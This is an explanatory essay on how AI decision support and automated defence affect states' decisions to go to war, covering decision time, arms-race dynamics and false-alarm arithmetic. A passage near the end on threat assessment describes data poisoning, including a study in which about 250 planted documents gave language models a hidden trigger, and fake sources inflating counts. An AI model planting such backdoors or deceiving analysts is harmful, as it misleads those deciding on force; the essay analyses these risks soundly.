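# AI, Shrinking Decision Time and the State's Decision to Use Force

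## How states decide to use force, and where AI enters

The resort to force is a state's decision to begin using armed force against another state or group. Before making such a decision, governments now use artificial intelligence (AI) to help watch for threats, judge what an adversary intends, and compare possible responses. Since about 2018, scholars of law and international politics have been asking how this affects the decision. One concern is how much time leaders have to decide. Software that sorts satellite images in seconds could give them more time to think, or it could speed up events so much that they have less. The other concern is the content of the decision, because the selection of evidence affects what leaders see as a threat and whether they come to see force as the only answer.

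### Who decides, and what they must decide

In most governments, a head of government or a small cabinet makes the final decision, but many other people contribute to it. Intelligence analysts gather evidence and assess what an adversary can do and intends to do. Military officers turn a political aim into options and estimate the losses and expense each would involve. Legal advisers say which options the law permits. The role of legislatures varies most from country to country. Some vote beforehand, while others can only ask questions afterwards. In the United States, only Congress has the constitutional power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered attacks without a declaration.

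The advisers may also disagree. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, many of them rivals, and in *Computer says, “war”*, the political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026) think different agencies will probably build their own AI systems. A president in a crisis might then receive several AI assessments that contradict one another.

All this work helps a state decide whether there is a threat and whether force is necessary to meet it. A government may be right about the threat but wrong about the need for force, as when it correctly judges that a neighbour is arming but mistakenly believes that only a strike will stop it. The lawyers Deeks, Lubell and Murray (2018) break the two questions down further in *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States*. A state that fears an attack wants to know how likely the attack is. A state that has already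 been attacked wants to know who did it, whether it needs force to respond, and how much force would be proportionate. International law applies its own tests to these answers, including necessity and imminence.

Both questions concern the decision to use force, not how to fight. The United Nations Charter, which prohibits force with a few explicit exceptions such as self-defence, governs that decision, while international humanitarian law governs the conduct of the fighting. Most public discussion of military AI concerns autonomous weapons, or the software Israel's forces used to pick targets in Gaza, and both belong to the conduct of war. A system could be very good at finding missile launchers in an unnecessary war, so its success rate is almost no evidence of whether AI helped or harmed the decision to go to war.

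### Two routes into the decision

Erskine and Miller describe two ways AI could enter the decision to use force. The first is through decision-support systems, software that gathers and analyses information or recommends options for the people who make the final decision.

Such systems date from the 1970s, when programmers wrote their decision trees by hand. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) uses the American colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) to explain what machine learning has changed. In the first two stages, image-recognition models pick out vehicles and weapons in sensor feeds, other models analyse intercepted messages and social media posts, and the software merges the results into one picture. In the third stage, a system can generate and rank courses of action. Vendors advertise that large language models, which are trained on text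 and answer in ordinary language, can draft the briefings officials read.

The American data company Palantir says its product MetaConstellation combines satellite, radar and other feeds, alerts users when events meet a condition they have set, and takes questions in plain English. If a state set an alert for the movement of an adversary's missile launchers, its first notice of a crisis would come from software. Wood and colleagues caution that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without further scrutiny.

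A person still makes the final decision, but how reassuring that is remains disputed. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 policy memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Their example, a targeting analyst with a ranked list of targets, concerns the conduct of war, but the reasoning seems to apply to a state's decision to use force as well. A minister who receives three ranked options may never learn of a fourth that the software discarded.

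The second route is automated self-defence, in which a government authorises a system in advance to respond to an attack without a fresh human decision. Deeks and colleagues thought this was most likely in cyber operations, because attacks arrive faster than any official could react. The system would have to classify the incoming operation as an armed attack or something less, choose a response, and keep that response within the law. Many militaries already had automatic defences when Deeks and colleagues wrote, but these were mostly fixed systems for stopping an incoming threat. Deeks and colleagues expected systems that could counter-attack, and warned that if two opposing states both had one, they could be in an armed conflict before either knew it. People would still have made a decision, but months earlier, when they approved the rules without knowing the circumstances.

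The routes are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Erskine and Miller point out that once a government builds decision support into its command systems, it has met most of the technical conditions for letting the machine act by itself.

### The research that framed the problem

Erskine and Miller count the article by Deeks, Lubell and Murray among a handful of pioneering works on a generally neglected subject. The article discusses AI's possible benefits as well as its risks. The three lawyers observe that health officials routinely calculate the harm from false positives and false negatives, and they doubt that leaders considering war are as careful. An algorithm might help a state estimate how much damage it would suffer if it waited and an attack came, and how much it would cause if it struck first when no attack was coming.

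They doubt whether anyone could build such a thing well. Machine learning finds correlations in past cases, so it suits cyber attacks, which leave recognisable patterns in network traffic. It is poorly suited to conventional war because there have been few internationally recognised armed attacks since 1945, the circumstances vary enormously, and states sometimes mass troops as a bluff. Their other concern is that, while governments have always been unwilling to explain some decisions to use force, one that relied on an opaque model might be unable to. They therefore distinguish an algorithm that informs a decision from one that makes it, and regard the first as far less radical.

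Erskine, at the Australian National University, and Miller, at Harvard, then set up a research programme on the question. *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine's policy report for the project, describes two and a half years of work from 2022 to 2025, with funding from Australia's Department of Defence. The work included two workshops and a day of discussion with senior Australian officials. The project organised its findings around four "complications".

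The first is the displacement of human judgement. Deterrence depends on each side assuming that people make the other side's decisions, and that those people feel fear, show restraint and can recognise a signal. An autonomous underwater vehicle that cannot interpret a warning shot violates that assumption. The second is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without enough checking, together with the slow loss of skill in people who stop exercising their own judgement.

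The third complication is opacity, which raises concerns about legitimacy. Other states and a country's own citizens expect a government to justify going to war, and they sometimes re-examine that justification years later, as Britain's official inquiry did with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Sarah Logan, a contributor to the project, notes that such reviews depend on the documents that bureaucracies leave behind, and a model's inner workings are a poor substitute for meeting minutes. The fourth complication is change in the organisations themselves. Erskine and Jenny Davis argue that a state which embeds these systems throughout its institutions may become worse at learning, and so less responsive when other states censure it.

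Some contributors are more hopeful. In the same policy report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes suggest that AI could help leaders notice that an adversary is acting out of fear, and that their own moves caused it. They illustrate this with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and the 1983 scare over NATO's Able Archer exercise. These are thought experiments, as is much of the pessimistic work, so the four complications are best read as well-argued hypotheses. Paul Lushenko's experiment on what makes US officers trust AI in strategic deliberations is one of the project's few direct measurements, but it measures attitudes, which may not predict what officers do in a crisis.

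### What governments have adopted

In *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), Erskine and Miller judged that AI already had "a limited and indirect impact" on decisions to initiate war. It affects these decisions indirectly through intelligence work. Agencies use machine learning to process what they collect, analysts write assessments from the results, and leaders read the assessments. In 2018, Deeks and colleagues suspected that this influence was greater than people appreciated, though several steps removed from the leaders.

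AI companies have since moved closer to national security work. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Meta opened its Llama models to national security agencies the same month, and its partner Scale AI promoted a version for planning operations and "understanding adversary vulnerabilities". In December OpenAI partnered with the arms maker Anduril on air defence. Erskine and Miller treat these deals as signs of what is coming, which is reasonable, though sales announcements don't show how officials used the products.

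Other tools reportedly predict attacks. Erskine and Miller mention tests by Rhombus Power, a national security consultancy, and by Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces to forecast Taliban attacks. The second example is less relevant here than it looks, because American forces were already fighting the Taliban and the forecasts were about where the next attack in that war might come. Predicting that a state at peace will start a war is a different problem, with far fewer past cases to learn from.

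The clearest statement of official intent is the AI strategy that the US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense is now called, issued on 9 January 2026 as a memorandum from its secretary, Pete Hegseth. A briefing by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes it as one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech on 12 January. The strategy sets up seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each due to give a first demonstration within six months. Several, covering drone swarms, office software and faster weapons development, have little to do with starting wars, but three are more relevant.

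| Project | Purpose in the strategy | Possible bearing on the resort to force |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | AI agents for battle management and decision support, starting from campaign planning | Officers draw up campaign plans before a war as well as during one |
| Ender's Foundry | Faster AI-enabled simulation | Simulations can inform estimates of how a war would go |
| Project Grant | Moving deterrence from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure" | Deterrence is aimed at adversaries with whom the country may still be at peace |

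The right-hand column is inference. The memorandum describes Project Grant in one sentence, and its public text does not discuss a president's choice to begin a war. There is also a classified annex.

The text clearly prioritises speed. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches its users' intentions. He ordered monthly reports on how fast each project deploys its systems and how quickly operations cycle. He wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to learn how a model behaves when an analyst asks it about an adversary's intentions. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Hegseth also asked for measures of usage and mission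 impact, but not of how well people evaluate the systems' output.

None of this is a documented case of AI helping to start a war. Erskine and Miller concede this in their 2026 article, which calls the direct use of AI in decisions to use force "speculative" as well as "imminent and inevitable". They base that forecast on the spread of AI through medicine, criminal justice and aviation, states' fear of falling behind their rivals, and the commercial interests of technology companies. These are fairly good reasons to expect such use, but they do not show that it has happened. International negotiators have concentrated on weapons and have rarely discussed AI's role in the decision to use force.

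### The war with Iran

The best place to look for such an observation is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, because American forces used AI in it on an unprecedented scale. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites US officials who said that the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform, identified priority targets and helped choose weapons for them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. These accounts concern how the war was fought, not the decision to start it. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success, a question a leader needs to ask before the first strike.

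Other reported uses are more ambiguous. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" during the strikes. A president might also want assessments and simulations before deciding to strike, but the report describes their use only during the strikes, and the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, noted within days of the attack that the details were not public. The closest claim to AI involvement in the decision is in The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026), which links Claude to the timing of the strike. If that is right, AI had some bearing on when the war began, but that would not explain why Washington chose to fight.

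The public evidence on that choice is about people. According to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Kurdistan24's *US Intelligence Warned Trump Killing Khamenei Could Backfire* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, delivered an assessment that killing Iran's supreme leader could bring a more extreme government to power, and Vice President JD Vance opposed the war altogether. The White House said there were indications that Iran was about to launch missiles. A day later, Pentagon briefers told congressional staff that they had no sign of Iran preparing to strike first, according to CNN reporting relayed by Inquisitr's *Pentagon Reveals Shocking Information Regarding Trump’s Attack On Iran* (2026). O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, concludes that the failure lay in the president's decision-making, not the analysis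 he received. This looks like nearly the opposite of automation bias, since the president set aside his analysts' warnings, whatever software they had used to prepare them.

In April 2026 a Ukrainian technology site raised the rival hypothesis that AI models in pre-war simulations had produced the results planners hoped for, including a quick collapse of the regime in Tehran (ITnews' *Війна з Іраном могла початися через "психоз" ШІ*, or "The war with Iran may have begun through AI 'psychosis'"). The article offered no simulation output or witness. The intelligence warnings are some evidence against the hypothesis, but they do not refute it, because military planners and intelligence analysts work separately and a president can listen to one group and ignore the other. As of late November 2026, no public evidence shows that AI shaped the decision to begin this war, but because so much of the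 record is secret, this is only weak evidence that AI played no part.

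## How faster analysis can leave less time to think

No public record shows AI shaping a decision to go to war, so most of the argument about decision time rests on models of how states make such decisions. The most influential model comes from air combat.

### Boyd's loop and what militaries made of it

A decision cycle is the sequence of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting that people repeat as events unfold. John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a theorist, based his OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop on it. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by using his training and experience to work out what he is seeing, decides on a manoeuvre, and acts. His action changes the situation for both pilots, and each starts again. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides published after his death, Boyd (2018) advised working at a faster tempo than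 the adversary or, better still, getting inside the adversary's cycle, so that the adversary is always responding to a situation that has already changed. He wanted a commander to compress his own time and stretch out the adversary's until the adversary became confused and began to over-react and under-react.

This makes sense in a dogfight but much less in a crisis between two states that are still at peace, because each needs the other to read its moves correctly and an over-reaction could start a war. Critics cited in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) similarly argue that the loop has little to offer outside air combat, for instance in managing nuclear brinkmanship. Johnson defends the loop as an analogy for how commanders think, which he believes is all Boyd intended.

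His defence depends on the second step, orientation, which includes culture, past experience and new information. Boyd held that it shapes what people notice as well as what they decide. For a government, this is the step at which a minister concludes that a neighbour is arming out of fear, or out of ambition. It takes time, and militaries tended to neglect it. Tremblay, a US Marine Corps major, complained in his thesis *Shaping and Adapting* (2015) that his service had come to prize absolute speed over relative speed and effectiveness, and that the tidy four-step diagram in its manuals was "highly misleading". He partly blamed Boyd, who wrote almost no prose and explained himself in briefings that few instructors ever saw in full. According to Chuck Spinney, a close associate of Boyd quoted in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, Boyd himself came to care about "quickness" relative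 to an opponent, which people often confuse with raw speed. Without it, according to a passage in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), someone can react very fast and still be constantly surprised, because he has learned nothing about his opponent.

The critics are right, though they sometimes make Boyd sound more patient than he was. His slides do call for a faster tempo. Militaries kept that part and dropped the rest, including what Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, describes as knowing when to slow down. The simplified loop now shapes how planners talk about AI. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, cites a description of the US Air Force's main command-and-control concept in which the concept centres on "information over the OODA loop".

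### A time budget

A subtraction shows how much time a crisis leaves for thought:

deliberation time = time until a response is useless − time for sensing, processing and communication − time to carry out the response

The opponent often controls how long a response remains useful. Channel NewsAsia's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers and drove away, so a launcher could be miles away by the time American radar had found its position.

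Suppose a government has 30 minutes before any response would be useless (all figures here are invented). Sensing and processing take 12 minutes and carrying out the response takes 6, which leaves 12 for deliberation. The government then buys an AI system that cuts processing by 6 minutes, so its leaders have 18 minutes to deliberate. Later its rival fields faster forces and the 30 minutes shrink to 20, which leaves the leaders 8 minutes to deliberate, fewer than they had before the government bought the system.

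| Situation (invented figures, in minutes) | Until a response is useless | Sensing, processing, communication | Carrying out the response | Left for deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| AI speeds up the analysis | 30 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| The rival's forces also get faster | 20 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| The rival gets faster and the state has no AI | 20 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Leaders gain thinking time only if faster analysis saves more minutes than the shorter deadline removes. Here they save 6 minutes and lose 10. If the rival had cut the deadline only to 24 minutes, their thinking time would have stayed the same. The last row shows why the purchase can still look like a success. Officials could truthfully say that AI gives the leaders 6 more minutes than they would have without it, although the leaders have 4 fewer than before the rival's forces and their own software got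 faster.

Processing and thinking overlap, though the subtraction treats them as separate. Analysts think while they process, and ministers talk while they wait for the next report. If an analyst used to spend those 6 minutes comparing two images and noticing that one looked odd, some of the time saved was deliberation, even though the table shows it as a gain.

### Why both sides speed up

The same invented figures show how two governments could end up with less time than either wants. Two identical states, A and B, can each stay slow or speed up. A state that speeds up buys both faster analysis, which saves it 6 minutes, and faster forces, which cut the other side's deadline from 30 minutes to 20. The table gives the minutes each state has left for deliberation, with A's first.

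| | B stays slow | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays slow** | 12, 12 | 2, 18 |
| **A speeds up** | 18, 2 | 8, 8 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever B does, A gets more time by speeding up. A has 18 minutes instead of 12 if B stays slow, and 8 instead of 2 if B speeds up. B reasons the same way, so both speed up and get 8 minutes each, although both would have preferred the 12 they had when neither did.

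The result assumes that states acquire faster analysis and faster forces together. If each state could buy only the analysis, both would have 18 minutes and the problem would not arise. But the leading American system combines them. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research centre, describes how a user of Palantir's Maven platform can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike in a single interface. A rival that learned a state had bought such a system could hardly assume it was only for reading satellite images.

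The table also assumes that governments value time to think. A government confident of winning a fast war might speed up even if its rival promised to stay slow, and it would then face no dilemma. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy for the US Department of War is hard to classify. He wrote that military AI "is going to be a race for the foreseeable future" (quoted by Channel NewsAsia). An official who believes this assumes the right-hand column, where speeding up is obviously better. Johnson likewise expects militaries to adopt AI to gain a first-mover advantage and to feel less vulnerable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that the United States, China and Russia are all experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures. That is consistent with a race, but it doesn't show that any of the three would agree to stay slow if the others offered to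 do the same.

### How much faster, and who says so

The best-known acceleration figure measures staffing rather than speed. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that the corps, with roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. She based her study on interviews and on watching one development exercise in June 2023. She focused on how the Army built the system and left out operational details because it was still in use, so readers cannot check what "performance" meant.

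Others have since overstated the comparison. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, and the commentary in Channel NewsAsia says the corps reduced a team from 2,000 to 20. Probasco's passage supports neither claim, because she compared the staff of two cells in different settings, some two decades apart.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, made the boldest claim about speed when he said in 2026, during the war with Iran, that AI tools could turn processes that had taken hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. Arab News reported in September that he had not named the systems, and he doesn't seem to have named the processes either. Kahn and colleagues, citing press reports on the same campaign, write that information reached senior commanders in minutes. Both accounts could be right if Cooper meant a single step, such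 as searching a database, and the press reports covered the whole chain of steps. Still, Cooper was describing his own side's tools, and no published timings support his figure.

CSIS also says that American forces struck ten times as many targets on the first day of the war as would have been possible before Maven. It cites an anonymous official's estimate, given to the journalist Katrina Manson, that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The number of targets struck depends on aircraft, missiles and prior planning as well as software, so it is weak evidence of how much time AI saved. All these figures come from a war or from rehearsals for one, and none measures how long a president or cabinet had to consider whether to fight.

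### When the work grows faster than the staff

Extra work can also use up the time that faster analysis saves. According to Probasco, Army leaders hoped that Maven would let firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Suppose 20 reviewers had to check 1,000 recommendations an hour. Together they would have 20 × 3,600 = 72,000 seconds, or 72 seconds for each recommendation. If a rule required two people to check each one, each reviewer would have 36 seconds. This staffing is only an illustration, since Probasco doesn't report that the Army planned to have 20 people handle 1,000 decisions an hour.

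Seventy-two seconds may be plenty for an easy case. If 900 of the recommendations were obvious and took 20 seconds each, the reviewers could spend nine minutes on each of the other 100. But this requires sorting the easy cases from the hard ones first, and if the software does the sorting, a hard case it mislabels as easy gets only 20 seconds.

It is largely unknown how long real reviewers take. Early reports said that Israeli officers had only seconds to judge targets from a system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

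The analysts who decide what a cabinet sees before it chooses whether to go to war might face close to 1,000 recommendations an hour, though the cabinet itself never will. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. Before AI, most such images went unexamined. AI software can scan all of them and flag every convoy and missile launcher. A small staff then has to judge which flags mean that a neighbour is preparing to attack, and may have less time for each one because there is more to review.

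### From the battlefield to the cabinet

Johnson argues that governments cannot confine fast targeting to the tactical level and keep the top level slow, so fast targeting matters more to the resort to force. He borrows the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a tightly coupled system, in which the parts are so closely connected that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Johnson puts AI systems at this extreme, whereas a university is loosely coupled and usually has time to recover when something goes wrong. He adds that fighting and politics affect each other, and that even minor disputes between states can have strategic consequences.

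Suppose two states at peace patrol a disputed strait with drones. At 10:00 one side's software classifies a turn by the other's drone as the start of an attack, and a local commander with authority to defend his ships shoots the drone down. By 10:05 the other side's system has located the missile battery and recommended a strike, which a second local commander approves. The strike kills six soldiers. The first side's ministers meet at 11:00. They had planned to discuss whether to continue the patrols, but now they have to decide how to respond to the deaths while the other side's forces are on alert and another exchange may be minutes away. None of them chose to use force, but the local commanders' decisions have left them far less time to think.

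Officials and experts share this worry. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in October 2026 that AI was speeding up military operations and that opaque systems raised the risk of unintended escalation (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026). A month earlier, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval might not be enough to keep control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). Both are warnings from informed people, and neither describes an actual crisis in which leaders lost control.

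Johnson's conclusion also seems too strong. Governments have often chosen not to escalate border clashes, and they decide in advance how much a local commander may do alone. In the strait, the sequence would have stopped after the loss of a drone if only the capital could approve a strike on the battery. The speed of events is most likely to force political leaders to act when they have already delegated the authority to shoot, and when the losses are too public to ignore.

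### Does AI buy leaders time?

One hope is that AI will sort information and leave people more time to think. According to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), AI in early warning and surveillance could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it can extend the time for decision. Breaking Defense (2025) reported on a Washington debate about the same proposition, in which a former Pentagon official argued for giving AI a limited role in nuclear command. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, proposes a different benefit. An AI adviser might find compelling evidence that an alert was false, and so give leaders a reason to wait.

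*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023), by the American research organisation CNA, lists shorter decision time among the risks of AI. The political scientist Horowitz (2026) notes that the evidence on how militaries will bring AI into nuclear systems is "nascent" at best, and that leaders who are aware of the risks might be more careful about where they use algorithms.

Some of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about what sets the deadline. Most of the hopeful examples involve missile warning, where the missile's flight time sets it. Faster software on either side doesn't make a missile already in the air arrive sooner, so the leader can use the minutes saved in processing. The gloomier predictions tend to be based on the assumption that the deadline comes sooner as forces on both sides speed up.

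Some evidence suggests that analysts could gain time to think. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said that before systems like Maven his people spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. In a ten-hour shift, that would leave 18 minutes for analysis. Software that halved the collecting time would free almost five hours. Cukor was recalling his experience, not reporting a time study, and he has an obvious interest in the project's reputation, but even a much smaller saving would be large compared with 18 minutes.

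How to use the five hours is a choice. In the American examples, the gains went mainly into smaller teams, more targets and earlier strikes. Cooper said his tools helped leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", which describes using the time to act sooner. Forces that are fighting or training to fight would be expected to do this, but their choices are little evidence of how a cabinet at peace would behave.

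Suppose a government learns at noon, instead of at six in the evening, that a neighbour's missile launchers have left their base and will disperse by midnight. It could use the extra six hours to check the report with a second agency and telephone the neighbour's capital, or to bomb the launchers while they are still on the road. Bombing is more tempting if leaders believe that the neighbour is about to fire, or that they will never again have such an easy target. Officials are more likely to use the saved time to think when waiting does little harm and nobody is judging them by their speed. Hegseth's strategy, with its monthly reports on how quickly operations cycle, makes this less likely. A required pause could protect some of the saved time, provided that leaders didn't waive it in a crisis.

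Many decisions to use force have no deadline set from outside the government. For example, a rival may be building up its army over several years, or a government may be deciding whether to punish an attack that is already over or intervene in another country's civil war. If the government has 60 days and AI cuts two days from the processing, the gain hardly matters, because leaders deliberate for as long as they are willing to keep talking.

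During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy largely chose how long to deliberate, though the Soviet missiles were nearing readiness and put some pressure on him. He and his advisers debated in secret for almost a week before he announced a naval blockade, and several who had first favoured an air strike changed their minds. Faster analysis of the reconnaissance photographs might have given him a few more days to decide, but a polished strike plan on the first morning might have led him to act without that week of debate.

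Officials sometimes disagree about how much time they have, as they did before the 2026 attack on Iran. The White House said Iran was about to launch missiles, which, if true, left Washington perhaps only days or hours to decide. Pentagon briefers saw no sign of this, and if they were right, Washington had as long as it wanted. The time available depended on a judgement about Iran's intentions, which faster processing could inform but not settle.

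## How data becomes a judgement that a threat exists

A threat assessment is a judgement about whether an adversary can attack and intends to, how soon it might do so, and how confident analysts are in those conclusions. Leaders seldom see the underlying data. By the time a minister hears that a neighbour is preparing for war, people and software have collected images and reports, labelled their contents, looked for a pattern, decided that the pattern warranted an alarm, and summarised the result in a page. AI can now do some of the work at each of these steps, and a mistake made early is hard to see later.

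### From collection to briefing

Evidence of military movements has become easy to collect. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a Chinese company claimed to have cross-checked ship and flight data to track more than 100 American warships and record over 100,000 military-related movements in a few days around the start of February 2026. US officials doubted that such firms could penetrate stealth communications, but the industry's growth worried them.

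Much open data of this kind comes from ships and aircraft that broadcast their own positions, and a crew that wants to hide can turn the transmitter off. The gaps are therefore largest where an adversary has most reason to create them, and software with no record of a gap may treat "no launchers seen" as "no launchers". Fortune (2024) described an early success of AI in intelligence, in which a Silicon Valley contractor used unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking and got results far beyond those of human-only analysis. That work avoided most of the problem of gaps because traffickers have to find buyers, ship goods and collect money again and again. Gaps matter more in detecting a surprise attack, because the government planning it acts once and tries to leave no trace.

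An adversary can also add false evidence. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies simulated an army group in south-east England with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. Generative AI makes some kinds of fabrication much easier. *Artificial Eyes*, a study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, warns that the technology could degrade the value of open-source information, and that Chinese counterintelligence could use it this way. The study draws on military journals, patents and procurement records, which are better evidence of what Chinese officers are interested in than of what they have done. A simple deception takes little skill. If one invented news story about a troop movement is rewritten into ten versions, a system that counts sources will count them as ten.

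Data poisoning is a slower kind of deception, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in a model's training data so that the model later makes the mistake the attacker wants. Suppose a state drives its missile launchers out of their base and back every Thursday for two years. A model trained on satellite images of the base will learn to treat Thursday departures as harmless. The state has misled the model using only genuine images, without hacking anything. Egypt did something similar to human analysts in 1973, when it held military exercises near the Suez Canal so often that its preparations for war looked routine.

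Attackers can poison language models too. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 planted documents could give a hidden fault to models of every size they tested, however much clean text the models had learned from. This crude fault made a model write gibberish when given a trigger phrase. Getting a model to misjudge one country's intentions without anyone noticing would presumably be much harder.

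Labelling follows collection and can go wrong without any deception. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea. According to Air Force Times (2025), a data link had been down for about three hours that evening, and the two Super Hornets that the ship would target were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly". The crew believed that the link and the system for identifying friendly aircraft were working. Given the wrong label, the decisions that followed were reasonable enough.

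Labels also go out of date. During the 2026 war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Sources told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, Air Force Times reported. People familiar with the campaign blamed humans, not AI, for the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reported. The strike was part of a war already under way, but a system that estimates whether a neighbour is about to attack could easily rely on outdated databases too.

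The system then compares the labelled data with past cases to produce a score or a prediction, which depends on the adversary still behaving as it used to. Before October 1973, Israeli military intelligence believed that Egypt would not attack until it had the aircraft and missiles to strike deep inside Israel. The analysts had good sources for this, and it had probably been true. Then President Sadat decided on a limited war without waiting for the weapons. The analysts kept relying on the old assumption until Egyptian troops crossed the canal. A model trained on Egyptian behaviour up to 1972 would probably have made the same mistake, perhaps after a long run of accurate predictions.

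Uncertainty tends to get lost when intelligence is summarised. Suppose an analyst is 80 per cent sure that the objects in an image are missile launchers, and 70 per cent sure that, if they are launchers, they are dispersing for war and not for an exercise. The chance that both are true is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, which is only slightly better than even. A drafter who describes each judgement as "likely" will be tempted to call the conclusion "likely" too, and a language model can write the same sentence fluently. The leader, who may hear it in a two-minute oral briefing, cannot tell from it that the probability is 56 per cent or that no intercepted message supported the image.

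### Why most alarms would be false

A person has to decide how high a score must be before the system raises an alarm. When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is highly accurate. Suppose an attack is under way in 1 of every 10,000 cases. The system catches 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of cases without an attack. About 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

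To see why, take a million cases. In 100 of them an attack is under way, and the system catches 99. In the other 999,900 there is no attack, but 1 per cent of that is 9,999 false alarms. So 99 of 10,098 alarms are right:

chance of an attack, given an alarm = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.98 per cent

If the system checked one case a day, 10,000 cases would take about 27 years. In that time, officials would get about 100 false alarms, or three or four a year, and one real one. By the time the real one came, they might have stopped taking the alarms seriously.

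The alarm is still useful because it raises the estimated chance of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. That is a good reason to examine the evidence more closely, but it is far too weak to justify a strike. A second detector of the same quality helps a great deal, provided its errors are fully independent of the first one's.

| In a million cases | Real attacks | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
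|---|---|---|---|
| One detector raises an alarm | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| A second, independent detector agrees | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| A third, independent detector agrees | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Independence is hard to get. If the second detector analyses the same data in the same way, it repeats all 9,999 false alarms, and its agreement adds nothing. Even partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose that one false alarm in ten has a cause that sets off both detectors, such as a corrupted satellite feed, while the rest of their errors are independent. About 1,090 false alarms would then survive the second detector along with the 98 real ones, and an alarm from both would be right only 8 per cent of the time. Two agencies that buy the same commercial model, or query the same database in different ways, could easily share more than a tenth of their false alarms. A cabinet told that two systems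 agree therefore needs to know what those systems have in common.

Officials can also raise the threshold. Say that a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 90 per cent. The million cases now produce about 1,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and 8 per cent of alarms are right, but the system misses 10 attacks instead of 1. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. As a rough rule, a response makes sense when

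chance of attack × harm of failing to respond > chance of no attack × harm of responding for nothing

A single alarm from the original detector would justify a response only if failing to respond to a real attack were about 100 times as bad as responding to a false alarm. That is easily true if the response is a phone call or another satellite pass, but much harder to believe if it is an air strike on a country that was doing nothing. So a sensible government would want a far higher threshold for using force than for looking again.

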